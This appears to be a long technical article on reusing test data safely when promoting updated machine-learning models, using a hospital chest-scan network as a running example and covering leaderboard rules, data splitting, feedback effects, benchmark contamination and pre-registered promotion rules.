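*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool that does this calculation for software teams. Continuous integration means running automatic tests whenever a programmer submits new code. The team writes a condition for new models, such as an accuracy at least two points above the old model's. It also states the error it will tolerate and how many models it plans to test. The tool calculates how many labelled cases this requires, passes or fails each model, and raises an alarm when the planned number of tests is used up. The team must then supply a new test set, and the developers can use the old one to build models. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) similarly recommends keeping several test sets and demoting the old one after each round.

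The number of test cases needed depends heavily on the precision required. For 32 models, full pass-or-fail feedback and a 0.01% chance of error, Renggli and colleagues calculate 6,279 cases for a margin of five points and about 157,000 for a margin of one point. They reduce the requirement by up to a factor of 100 under certain common conditions. They consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels per 32 models reasonable, since two to four engineers can produce that many in a day at two seconds per label. A radiologist can't read a chest scan that fast, so a hospital has to accept a wider margin or test less often.

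The tool can also withhold all feedback by sending the results to an address the developers can't read. The network can't use this option, because promotion reveals the result. A more useful setting allows feedback until the first pass and then requires a new test set. If every test so far has failed, the engineers can be on only one path through the tree, so 12 tests involve at most 12 possible candidates. The margin is then 5.2 points rather than 7.5, even though each candidate depends on the previous result.

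Dwork and colleagues describe a more flexible scheme, SparseValidate, which limits how many times the rarer of the two answers may occur. If the network replaced its test scans after the third pass, 12 tests would involve 298 possible candidates and the margin would be 6.6 points. A network that rarely promotes anything can therefore keep a test set longer than one that promotes every month. It should count both passes and tests when deciding whether to replace the set.

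### Less waste in the correction

Sharing the 5% equally among 4,095 candidates wastes most of it on candidates that nobody will build. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) presents procedures that recover part of it. Four of the six researchers worked at the FDA, though the paper does not represent the agency's position. The procedures are meant for medical device makers who can't assemble a new test set for every small update. They report only whether an update passes or fails, and they limit the chance of approving even one unacceptable update.

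The simplest improvement is to divide the allowance unequally and recycle it. A developer who expects most updates to pass can give more of the allowance to paths with many passes. When a candidate passes, its share goes to later candidates, which then face a less strict test.

Another procedure relaxes the test to account for similarity between candidates. Candidates tested during a run of failures usually resemble one another, so luck affects their results in similar ways, and treating each one as a separate chance of error is too cautious. The procedure calculates how much the results overlap to decide how far to relax the test.

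The most elaborate procedure requires the developer to write down in advance exactly how it would update the model if it had no test results, such as by retraining every month on all the data so far. The correction gets smaller as the real candidates get closer to this plan, because a developer who ignores the test results can't overfit to them. The planned versions never go into service, and nobody sees how they score.

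Feng and colleagues tried these procedures in two simulations, measuring performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. In the first simulation, the original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. A simulated developer tried 50 changes on the same 100 test cases and, whenever a change passed, pushed further in the same direction. Uncorrected tests with a 10% error rate approved at least one bad change in 75% of the runs. By the end, the model's AUC appeared on these tests to have risen by at least 0.02, but it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average. All the corrected procedures kept the rate of bad approvals at or below 10%.

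The developer in this simulation saw only passes and fails, so withholding the scores was not enough protection without a stricter test. However, the 75% doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because 50 tests without a correction for multiple testing would probably have approved some bad changes even if the developer had chosen every change in advance.

In the second simulation, the developer retrained the model on a growing supply of data, so most updates improved it. The developer could run 15 tests on 800 cases.

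| Procedure | Updates approved, on average |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for every possible candidate | 2 |
| Recycled allowance | 4.5 |
| Recycling, adjusted for similarity | 5 |
| Recycling, adjusted for a plan written in advance | 5.5 |

With the written plan, the last approved model had an average AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.75 with equal shares. Most of the extra approvals came from recycling, which is the easiest part to implement. The methods ranked in the same order on intensive-care records, where the model predicted dangerously low blood pressure 30 minutes ahead and the test set had 500 admissions. The differences were smaller there because the models improved quickly at first and then levelled off.

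These experiments also show how a team can quantify improvement from pass-or-fail results. To pass, a candidate had to beat the original model by a set margin, which rose by 0.01 after each approval. Each pass therefore established a minimum gain without the team needing to see the score.

### The Ladder

In a typical machine-learning competition, teams submit predictions many times and a public leaderboard shows each team's best score. Organisers can't hide the scores completely, because participants want to see where they stand. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a rule for deciding when to publish a new score. The rule compares each submission with the team's previous best. If the submission is better by a set margin, the leaderboard shows its score, rounded. Otherwise the old score stays, and the team can't tell whether it narrowly missed the margin or did much worse.

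Because the displayed score changes only a few times, there are few possible histories and the tree stays small. Blum and Hardt prove that for $k$ submissions and $n$ test cases, the error of the displayed score is at most of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. If the leaderboard instead shows every score precisely, a participant can create an error of order $\sqrt{k/n}$ by submitting random guesses, keeping those that score better than half, and taking a majority vote among them. The vote adds up coincidences, as the 500 attributes did. On 4,000 test cases, a thousand random submissions would be enough to score about 61% without any predictive ability.

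When Blum and Hardt simulated this attack, the error in the Ladder's scores was no larger than chance would produce in the best of the random submissions.

The Ladder also has a version that sets its own margin, at one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. A submission with no real gain would clear that margin about 15% of the time, so the rule suits a leaderboard better than a promotion decision. The Ladder is also weaker against participants with several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test cases it needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Three hospital teams that share a test set but keep separate records would be in the same position as one participant with three accounts.

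### Why public benchmarks held up

The main objection to this caution is that researchers have reused public test sets for years with little visible harm. Blum and Hardt found an example when they replayed 1,785 submissions from a photo-rating competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts such contests. Their Ladder algorithm produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's precise scores because the participants had barely overfitted.

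Larger studies from 2019 had similar results. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that when Recht and colleagues tested models on new data for ImageNet, an image benchmark used in thousands of papers, the models ranked in much the same order as before. Roelofs and colleagues compared public Kaggle scores with scores on data that participants could never query. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) reports that their study covered about a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) reached a similar conclusion for six forecasting contests, and suggests that the public leaderboard may have helped participants notice when they were overfitting to their own validation data.

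One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that people who use a test set only to check whether their latest model is well ahead of their previous best are in effect following the Ladder by hand. Similarity between models also helps keep the test set reliable, as it does when a team chooses among finished candidates.

This evidence is a good reason not to assume that a reused test set is worthless, but it is weaker support for reusing a small one to approve small gains. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* puts the usual size of a machine-learning test set at ten thousand cases or more. The hospital network's test set has one thousand, which makes its sampling errors about three times as large. A stable ranking of models that differ widely also doesn't show that a half-point gain is real. The studies mostly describe people who chose what to try next, at a time when few could automate that choice.

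### Automated search

A program can test far more candidates than an engineer, and it can act on differences that an engineer would dismiss as noise. If it tested one candidate a day on the network's thousand scans and received only a pass or fail result for each, the guaranteed margin of error after a year would be 36 points.

*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalyses seven collections of tuning runs that recorded scores on both the tuning data and separate test data. Runs in which tuning had brought almost no improvement were excluded. In about 60% of the rest, the final setting did at least as well on the test data as every earlier setting that had held the best tuning score. In about 10%, the final setting was worse than the first one tried. The searches picked settings at random or from a fixed grid, so earlier results did not influence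 later trials, and the losses came from selection rather than adaptive reuse.

Schneider and colleagues also describe a more relevant 2025 experiment by Schröder and colleagues, which compared random search with Bayesian optimisation on 64 datasets. Bayesian optimisation, which uses past scores to decide what to try next, overstated its results more, and the part of the overstatement due to adaptation grew with the number of trials. Larger validation sets reduced the overstatement due to selection, but the part due to adaptation could persist. An earlier study of 17 datasets, by Fabris and Freitas, found no significant link between the number of trials and the overstatement. Bayesian optimisation also found slightly better models, so the results give no reason to avoid adaptive search, but they do support testing the model it selects on data not used in the search.

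Nakajima (2026), in *Regimes*, tested a program that resembles the monthly update cycle more closely. Regimes improves an AI agent that answers questions about long chat histories. It examines the agent's mistakes, has a language model write a change to the agent's instructions or to its retrieval of past messages, and promotes the change if it passes a series of checks. Each run used 50 benchmark questions to design and screen changes and 100 others as a held-out test. Over five runs, the language model wrote 44 candidates:

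| Outcome | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Failed an automatic code check | 1 |
| Rejected on the 50 design questions | 27 |
| Rejected on the 100 held-out questions | 2 |
| Promoted | 14 |

Only 16 candidates reached the held-out questions, and no run tested more than seven candidates on them. Nakajima concludes that there was little pressure on the held-out set. The design was sensible because the initial screening used none of the held-out data. But the final check was lenient, because a candidate passed if accuracy did not fall. A change that altered a dozen answers, with equal chances of fixing or breaking each, would pass about 61% of the time.

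Four of the five runs ended with held-out gains of 5 to 10 points. The largest, from 78% to 88%, followed four promotions that had all passed on the same 100 questions. Its p-value of 0.006 was calculated as if for a single test, and Nakajima acknowledges that it doesn't account for the sequence of tests. With 100 questions, Hoeffding's margin for accuracy is 12 points for one test and 20 points after seven pass-or-fail results. The gains may well be real, but scores on the same questions used to approve the changes can't confirm them.

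The fifth run promoted six changes, starting at 78%, reaching 85% and ending at 79%. Nakajima blames the lenient threshold and the lack of a rule for stopping once progress had levelled off. This failure is separate from adaptive reuse, though the repeated promotions that caused it also wore out the test set.

Nakajima therefore proposes evaluating the promoted agent on a third split that is used neither to design changes nor to run the promotion checks. Regimes is one author's study of his own software, with one benchmark and one main model, so its numbers may not carry over to other systems. A third split would have been easy to set aside, because each run used 150 of the benchmark's 500 questions and left the other 350 unused, although earlier runs that helped shape the program had drawn on the same pool.

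## How to split data that keep arriving

The hospital network gets new scans every day, so it can't divide its data just once, as a researcher can with a benchmark of 500 questions. Many of the scans come from patients it has scanned before, and the labels arrive late. If the network assigned each scan to a stream at random, scans in different streams would still carry information about one another.

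### Assign patients, not scans

Suppose 10,000 scans arrive each month and, leaving audit aside, the network sends a random tenth of them to the validation stream and the rest to the adaptation stream. Suppose also that 40% of the scans come from patients who had two scans that month. When one of these goes to the validation stream, the patient's other scan has a 90% chance of going to the adaptation stream. So for about 360 of the 1,000 validation scans, the candidate will have trained on another scan from the same patient.

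The two scans show the same ribs, the same pacemaker and usually the same illness, so the candidate can get the second one right partly by recognising the chest. If it is 90% accurate on new patients and 95% accurate on patients it has trained on, its expected score is

$$0.64 \times 90\% + 0.36 \times 95\% = 91.8\%.$$

That is 1.8 points too high. Picking the best of 20 equal and independent candidates would produce the same average excess, but here the network tested only one. Comparing the candidate with the incumbent doesn't cancel the error, because the incumbent finished training before this month's scans arrived, so its score on them isn't inflated in the same way.

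The remedy is to assign each patient, rather than each scan, to a stream, so that all of the patient's scans go there, including future ones. A hash function can do this by turning each patient's record number into a number from 0 to 99 that looks random but is always the same for that patient. The hospital network can then reserve patients with numbers 0 to 9 for validation. Its hospitals must all use the same record number for each patient, or a patient who transfers may end up in two streams.

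More generally, the right unit to split by is the largest group within which one case helps to predict another. For a chatbot, that is usually the user, since one person's sessions resemble each other. For a model that will be sold to new hospitals, it is the hospital, which is one reason the FDA advises taking test data from other sites. The hospital network will mostly use its model at the hospitals that supply its training data, so new patients at those hospitals more closely match the patients the model will be used on. Holding back two of its ten hospitals would also give the network only two examples of an unfamiliar hospital, however many scans they produced.

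Repeated scans also carry less evidence. If each patient contributes $m$ scans, and the model's results on two scans of one patient have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ scans are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With two scans each and a correlation of 0.5, a thousand scans are worth 667. The network can avoid this loss by testing on one randomly chosen scan per patient.

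### Assign them on arrival

The network should assign each patient to fitting, promotion testing or audit before anyone has read the scan. Otherwise people will send cases where they seem most useful. An engineer who has too few scans of collapsed lungs will want all the new ones for training, which makes the test set easier. Suppose a thousand test scans would normally include 50 collapsed lungs, and a version that is 90% accurate overall gets 30 of those 50 right. Without them, its score rises to 91.6%.

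For this reason, FDA asks manufacturers how they will shield test data from development "at the outset of data collection". It also asks how they will limit the effect on test accuracy if they exclude poor-quality data. Dropping blurred scans after seeing which ones the candidate model missed amounts to assigning them late. A hash avoids late assignment because it uses only the record number, but the network still needs access rules to keep engineers out of the validation stream.

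### Time order and late labels

Splitting by patient doesn't separate past data from future data. A candidate trained on most of March's patients and tested on the rest has already learned from scans affected by March's flu wave and the scanner installed that month, but promotion depends on how well it will work in April. The network should therefore freeze the candidate at the end of March and test it on April scans from validation patients, which delays promotion until enough of those scans have arrived.

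*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) describes a cycle in which the developer locks the latest candidate before each new batch of data arrives.

In a cycle like this, some patients in the new batch will also have been in the training data. This overlap is only partly a flaw, because the model will also be used on returning patients. A test set split only by time measures accuracy on the real mix of new and returning patients, while one also split by patient measures accuracy on new patients. The network should prefer the second for promotion, because a candidate that has memorized last month's diagnoses can score well on patients whose condition is unchanged while missing changes in others.

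Labels cause a different problem because some take longer to arrive than others. Suppose a thousand test scans arrive evenly over 30 days, 200 of them urgent. Radiologists label urgent scans at once and routine ones after 15 days. At the end of the month they have labelled all 200 urgent scans but only 400 of the 800 routine ones. A version that is right on 80% of urgent scans and 92.5% of routine scans has a true accuracy of 90%, but it would score 88.3% on the labelled scans. The early result would also favour a candidate that catches more urgent scans but raises more false alarms.

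Feng's method assumes that every case in a batch has a gold-standard label, though Feng acknowledges that these labels are not always easy to get. The network can nearly meet this assumption by fixing the list of test scans on arrival and waiting until all their labels are due. It should then report how many labels are still missing.

### Near-duplicates

Assigning by patient doesn't catch every related pair. One patient may have two record numbers, or a hospital may export the same scan twice with different compression. Engineers often enlarge a training set with rotated or brightened copies, which is harmless only if the originals are in the adaptation stream. A data set that the network buys may contain the network's own old scans if one of its hospitals once gave them to a public archive.

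Before each training run, a program can compare image fingerprints across the streams and move matching scans to the same stream. If a candidate has already trained on a copy of a test scan, the network can drop that scan for both the candidate and the incumbent. The network should set the threshold for a match before it sees any scores, so that no one can use the threshold to remove test cases on which the candidate did badly. A threshold that is too loose would remove the easiest cases from the test set, because many healthy chests look alike.

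### How much goes to each stream

The precision of a test depends on the number of test cases, not on their share of the data. A tenth suits this network only because a tenth of its 10,000 scans gives the 1,000 it needs. A network with 2,000 scans a month would need to set aside half of them for the same precision, and one with 100,000 would need to set aside 1%.

Rare conditions may require a larger test set. With 50 collapsed lungs in the test set and 60% of them classified correctly, the standard error for that condition is 6.9 points. Reducing it to 3 points would take about 270 collapsed lungs, which means holding back more than 5,000 scans. The network can limit the labelling work by storing scans unlabelled and having radiologists read only the ones it needs.

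The remaining drawback is less training data. The network can move test scans to the adaptation stream after a decision, but then those patients' later scans must go there too. After several months, the validation stream would be short of patients who return often, and they tend to be sicker. Alternatively, the network can keep the same tenth of patients out of training permanently and test on their new scans each month. The engineers could then learn a little about later scans from earlier results on the same patients, but not much if they are told only whether each candidate passed.

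### Test-then-train evaluation

Some models update after every few cases instead of once a month. Their makers commonly use test-then-train evaluation, also known as *prequential* evaluation. The model predicts each case, a program scores the prediction, and only then does the model train on that case. Let $f_{t-1}$ be the model after $t-1$ cases, and let $x_t$ and $y_t$ be the next input and its label. The score after $T$ cases is

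$$A_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t, \qquad a_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f_{t-1}(x_t) = y_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Every label is used for both testing and training, so no data are set aside. The resulting score measures the updating procedure over its whole history rather than the current version. If accuracy rises by a point each month, from 80% in January to 91% in December, the average for the year is 85.5%.

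For a single procedure fixed in advance, this average is an unbiased estimate of how accurate the successive versions were when they made their predictions. It stays unbiased even though each version depends on all the earlier results, because the next case is still new to that version. A counterpart of Hoeffding's inequality with the same formula applies to such sequences, so 12,000 cases give a margin of 1.1 points.

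The guarantee fails if the team uses the same stream to choose the procedure. Suppose engineers replay last year's scans with 20 learning rates, which control how strongly each case changes the model, and report the best average score. They have again picked the highest of 20 noisy scores. They have also used December's scans to help set the learning rate for January, which would be impossible in live use.

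They can avoid this by making the choice part of the procedure. Each month the program uses the setting with the best record so far and scores it on the next month's scans. Feng applies a similar idea to promotion rules, giving more weight to those that would have led to lower losses on past data. The program may also withhold a prediction for a fixed penalty. In simulations it became cautious when the data changed sharply and approved updates quickly when the data were stable.

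Researchers who study models that learn a series of tasks have also used separate streams. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, objected to the common practice of running through the whole series many times to tune a model that was supposed to see each example once. They divided 20 tasks into two streams:

1. On the first three tasks, the program tries every setting, replaying the data as often as it likes, and keeps the setting with the best average accuracy.
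2. It then resets the model, so that nothing the model learned during tuning carries over.
3. The model goes through the other 17 tasks once with the chosen setting, and its score comes from separate test cases for those tasks.

One data set has 100 image classes, split into 20 tasks of five classes each. The hospital network could likewise tune its update schedule on one year's scans and measure it on the next year's. The scheme assumes that the tasks used for tuning and those used for measurement come from the same distribution. Tuning on only three tasks may also pick poor settings for a long run, because a model has little to forget by then.

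### When the last label predicts the next

Test-then-train scores can be misleading even without any tuning. Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, studied two large streams of photographs ordered by time stamp. In one, models had to identify which of 10,788 landmarks each photo showed. Random guessing would be right 0.01% of the time, but a program that repeated the previous label without using the photos was right 50% of the time, presumably because people upload several pictures of the same place in a row.

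Hammoud and colleagues then built a model to exploit the pattern, training only its final layer and only on the latest photos. They compared it with a model trained on random samples of all the photos so far.

| Landmark photos | Test-then-train accuracy | Accuracy on separate photos from the whole period |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the latest photos only | 82% | 5% |
| Trained on samples of all past photos | 34% | 42% |

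The model that had forgotten almost everything scored far higher than the other model on the usual measure. To remove the effect, Hammoud and colleagues test on slightly later photos. They choose the smallest gap at which the program that repeats labels does no better than chance. This gap was 256 photos for the landmarks and 16,384 for the other stream. With the gap, the forgetful model's accuracy fell by about 70 points, while the other model's barely changed.

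Runs of similar cases are a real feature of the stream, and a model that uses them can serve its users well if each true label arrives before the next case. In a hospital the label usually arrives later, and a radiologist would have no use for a copy of the previous patient's diagnosis. Test-then-train evaluation should therefore release each label to the model only when it would have been available in service. That change alone would remove most of the network's advantage.

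Both protocols come from research on image classifiers, but the constraints used in that field changed between them. Chaudhry and colleagues ruled out storing all past data. Hammoud and colleagues allowed it, because storage is cheap compared with training, and limited computation instead.

### Data the model has shaped

The incumbent affects the labels however carefully the network assigns its patients, because radiologists look harder at the scans it flags. Suppose 1,000 of a month's 10,000 scans are truly urgent, and the incumbent flags 800 of those. If radiologists recognise 98% of the urgent scans it flagged but only 70% of those it missed, they record 784 plus 140, or 924 urgent scans.

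Now suppose a candidate flags 850 of the urgent scans, made up of 750 that the incumbent caught and 100 that it missed.

| | Share of truly urgent scans flagged | Share of recorded urgent scans flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 80% | 84.8% |
| Candidate | 85% | 87.1% |
| Gain | 5 points | 2.3 points |

The records show less than half of the improvement. They also list 30 of the candidate's most valuable detections as false alarms, because no radiologist noticed that those scans were urgent. If radiologists read only flagged scans, the incumbent would appear to miss nothing, and no candidate could beat it. Training on such labels also teaches later candidates to repeat the incumbent's misses. Makers of chatbots face a related problem when they train a scorer on users' reactions to the current model.

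Blind rereading can fix most of this. The network draws a random sample of scans, flagged or not, and a second radiologist reads them without seeing the flag or the first report. Patients still benefit from the flags, and the label depends only on what the scan shows.

If the model changes the outcome itself, rereading can't recover what would have happened without the model. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) discusses a score for the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, and the aspirin prevents some cases. A new model fitted to the results would give similar women low scores, and doctors who trusted it would stop giving them aspirin.

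Repeating such updates may lead to a score that is stable but still wrong. In one illustration, a patient has a 50% risk without treatment and a 10% risk with full treatment, and doctors treat in proportion to the score. The score might settle at 30%. Doctors then give a milder treatment, the actual risk is 30%, and the prediction looks accurate even though the patient needed more treatment.

### A held-back group

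Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose that a random group of patients receive ordinary care without a score, so that their outcomes show the risk without the model's influence. The network can't assemble this group afterwards from patients who had a score but no treatment, because the score influenced who went untreated.

They call this group a "holdout set", but they hold it out from the model's influence and then train the next model on it. For promotion tests, the network would have to divide the group again, fitting candidate models on some patients and testing them on others.

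People in the group bear the cost. In the pre-eclampsia example, doctors allocate aspirin less accurately without the score, so more women in the group develop the condition. Too small a group, on the other hand, produces a poor model for everyone else. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions the total cost for $N$ patients can grow as slowly as $N^{2/3}$. A rough calculation gives the same rate. Suppose the network updates its score $U$ times and holds back $n$ patients each time. Leaving out constants, the cost is

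$$nU + \frac{N}{n} + \frac{N}{U}.$$

The first term is the harm to held-back patients, the second is the error from training on only $n$ of them, and the third is the error from using an ageing model between updates. The sum is smallest when $n = U = N^{1/3}$, which makes each term $N^{2/3}$. With ten times as many patients, the sum rises by a factor of 4.6. If the network never updated the score, or if it retrained the score on data the score had influenced, the error would affect everyone and the sum would rise tenfold.

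This favours a held-back group in large populations, but it doesn't determine how many patients a hospital should hold back. That number depends on the missing constants, such as how much harm a patient suffers without a score and how fast the model goes out of date. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues provide algorithms for estimating the best group size from such quantities. A small clinic might be unable to justify holding back enough patients to train on.

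Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, compare three ways to choose the group:

| Method | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Random patients | Represents the population | Patients lose the score without having agreed to it |
| Random hospitals or areas | Doctors treat all their own patients alike | Care depends on where a patient lives, and the chosen places may be unusual |
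| Volunteers | Patients consent | Volunteers differ from other patients, and some may feel pressured |

They argue that random selection better serves the population as a whole because it makes the updated model more accurate. But they hold that consent doesn't justify serious harm, so for some conditions even a group of volunteers would be unacceptable. Two of the researchers worked on both papers, so the ethical case isn't independent of the mathematical one.

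An alternative is to record every treatment and correct for its effect statistically. Chislett and colleagues consider this impractical in most British healthcare, where records rarely show how far a score influenced a decision. They add that a random held-back group can measure whether using the model helps patients, which accuracy scores cannot. For the chest scans, the network could use blind rereading for its monthly tests and hold patients back only if it wanted to measure that benefit. Holding them back would delay some urgent scans.

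### Contamination

A model can also be trained on scans before the network can assign them. *Contamination* means that test items, or their answers, were in the model's training data. Unlike selection bias, it can inflate the score even when only one candidate is tested once, and a larger test set from the same source doesn't reduce the inflation.

The best-documented recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from 12 public software projects. A model receives a bug description and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit that found contamination and faulty tests.

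To look for contamination, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for 15 turns on each problem. Each reproduced the original fix or details of the wording for some problems. OpenAI had given GPT-5 the answers, so it used another model to check that GPT-5's prompts hadn't revealed too much in the strongest cases. The results are good evidence that all three models had been trained on some of the problems, but they don't measure how many points this added to the models' scores.

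The faulty tests are a separate issue. OpenAI reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the benchmark. For example, one test required a function name that the description never mentioned. The 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately picked the problems that were hardest for models.

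The flaws also make contamination easier to detect, because a model that solves a flawed problem may have memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning included the software version that had introduced it. The model could have learned this from public release notes without seeing the benchmark, so removing exact copies of test items from the training data wouldn't have been enough. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 points. The best published score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, though OpenAI doesn't claim that contamination explains the rise.

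OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Epoch AI, a research group that runs SWE-bench Verified independently, also labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. But OpenAI later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation. Some tests rejected correct solutions, and others accepted incomplete ones.

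The hospital network would face the same risk if it built its candidates on a purchased model whose maker had trained on public scan archives. Sealing its old test scans now wouldn't help if they were already in one of those archives. The network would need scans made after the maker stopped collecting data, and radiologists would have to check their labels as carefully as those of older scans.

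## What a promotion test must fix in advance

The hospital network has to write down its measures, margins and decision rule before anyone opens the test data. Otherwise it can promote a worse candidate, even if it tests on a thousand fresh scans from patients whose data never reached the engineers, labelled by radiologists who didn't see the model's flags. For example, a candidate might gain half a point in accuracy but miss more collapsed lungs. The network could then justify promoting it by deciding, after seeing the results, that accuracy was the measure that mattered.

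### The steps of the decision

1. The network freezes the candidate and records a digital fingerprint of the whole version, including its weights, image preprocessing and flagging threshold. It can then check that the version it deploys is the one it tested.
2. It names the comparators. The candidate has to improve on the incumbent. It also has to hold up against a *reference version*, a fixed earlier version that shows whether small losses are adding up.
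3. It chooses the measures and their margins. On a *primary* measure, such as accuracy, the candidate must improve by a minimum amount. On a *protected* measure, such as the share of urgent scans flagged, it may lose no more than a set amount, called the *non-inferiority margin*.
4. It decides how many test scans to draw, from which dates and patients, who will label them, and how long to wait for late labels.
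5. It runs the candidate and the comparators on the same scans and applies the rule once.
6. It records the result as accepted, rejected or inconclusive.
7. If it accepts the candidate, it tries it in limited live use before full service.

Lonkar adds a set of mandatory checks that a good score can't offset, such as limits on data access or response time. The set should also include checks for rare disasters, because these barely change an average. If a software fault made the candidate skip one scan in 5,000, its accuracy would fall by at most 0.02 percentage points, but a hospital would not accept that fault in exchange for a better score elsewhere.

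### Choosing the margins

The minimum gain should reflect the cost of switching versions. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, a study of software that detects attacks on computer networks, give a simple formula for it:

$$\delta = \frac{\lambda_U}{\lambda_e N}.$$

Here $\lambda_U$ is the cost of deploying the update, $\lambda_e$ is the cost of one error, and $N$ is the number of cases over which the gain must offset the cost of deployment. Suppose that getting radiologists used to a new version costs the hospital network as much as 300 misclassified scans. To break even, the version needs an accuracy gain of half a percentage point if it will handle 60,000 scans over six months, but three points if the network expects to replace it after a month and 10,000 scans. The cost of training the candidate doesn't enter the formula,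 because the network has already paid it and can't recover it by rejecting the candidate.

In a non-inferiority test, the candidate passes only if the data rule out a loss larger than the margin. A non-significant result in an ordinary test for a difference doesn't rule out such a loss. Suppose the test set contains 100 urgent scans, and the candidate misses eight that the incumbent flagged but flags three that the incumbent missed. The candidate flags five fewer in total, which isn't a statistically significant difference, but the data are also compatible with a loss of ten percentage points, so they don't show that the candidate is safe. With a small enough test set, almost any two versions would show no significant difference.

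Ruling out a loss can take far more data than the network has. Suppose the candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent at finding urgent scans, and the two disagree on 10% of them. The network would need about 1,500 urgent scans to have an 80% chance of ruling out a two-point loss at a 5% error rate. If a tenth of its 1,000 monthly test scans are urgent, collecting them would take 15 months. With one month's 100 urgent scans, the candidate would have the same chance of passing only if the allowed loss were about eight points, which few doctors would accept. The network could test less often, reserve more patients for testing, or protect fewer measures, but it has to choose before the test.

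### Why an inconclusive result stays inconclusive

A result is inconclusive when the data show neither that the candidate meets the requirements nor that it fails them. The incumbent stays in service, as it would after a rejection, but Lonkar recommends logging the two outcomes separately. A rejected candidate needs a new design, while one with an inconclusive result may only need a larger test.

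Labelling a few hundred more scans and retesting whenever a candidate falls short makes a false pass more likely. Suppose a candidate has no real gain, and the network uses a test that passes such candidates 5% of the time. If the result falls short, the network adds another batch of the same size and retests on all the data, up to four times. The chance that the candidate eventually passes is then about 13%, because the network keeps testing after a failure but stops at the first pass, even if that pass is due to luck. With no limit on the number of batches, the candidate would eventually pass.

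Lonkar allows extra data only if the network planned the extension in advance or uses a test that stays valid under repeated looks. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues describe a test of the second kind, which works like a series of bets:

1. A program starts with one unit of imaginary money.
2. Before each test case, it stakes part of the money on the candidate doing better than the incumbent.
3. If the candidate has no real advantage, the money can't grow on average, whatever the stakes. The chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ units is at most $\alpha$.

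With $\alpha = 0.10$, the network could check the total after every scan and promote the candidate once the total reached ten units. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues build this idea into a gate that promotes the challenger (their term for the candidate) when a lower bound on the gain rises above zero, rejects it when an upper bound falls below zero, and otherwise waits for more cases, up to a fixed limit. Meanwhile, the incumbent stays in use and nobody may propose another challenger. The guarantee assumes that the challenger has no advantage at any point in the sequence of test cases, and it doesn't cover later cases of a different kind.

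A retest on fresh scans avoids the problem of repeated looks but still gives a bad candidate another chance to pass. If the network ran 12 independent tests a year at a 5% error rate, and no candidate had a real gain, it would have a 46% chance of promoting at least one. To control the error across a series of updates, the network needs to make each test stricter.

### Lonkar's adoption rule

Lonkar's rule applies a lower confidence bound $L_r$ to each measure $r$. This is a cautious estimate of the candidate's gain, which the true gain will probably exceed. The candidate passes if

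$$L_r \ge \delta_r \text{ for at least one primary measure, and } L_r \ge -\epsilon_r \text{ for every protected measure,}$$

where $\delta_r$ is the minimum gain and $\epsilon_r$ is the non-inferiority margin. It must also pass all the mandatory checks. On primary measures the rule compares the candidate with the incumbent, and on protected measures with the reference version. A network with two primary measures should also protect both of them, because otherwise a candidate could pass by gaining on one and losing heavily on the other. Each role then counts as a separate test.

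For candidate $j$, with an average observed gain of $\bar d_{j,r}$ on $n$ paired cases, the bound is

$$L_{j,r} = \bar d_{j,r} - \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/e_{j,r})}{n}}, \qquad e_{j,r} = \frac{3\alpha}{\pi^2 j^2 R}.$$

The full rule also subtracts an allowance for a scorer that favours the candidate. $R$ is the number of tests per candidate, and $e_{j,r}$ is the share of the total error rate $\alpha$ assigned to test $r$ of candidate $j$. The shares shrink as $1/j^2$ because the series $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots$ has a finite sum, $\pi^2/6$. However many candidates the network tests, the shares never add up to more than $\alpha/2$, and the other half of $\alpha$ covers errors in checking the scorer. The candidate count must continue after a rejection, because restarting it would reuse shares of $\alpha$ that earlier tests had already used.

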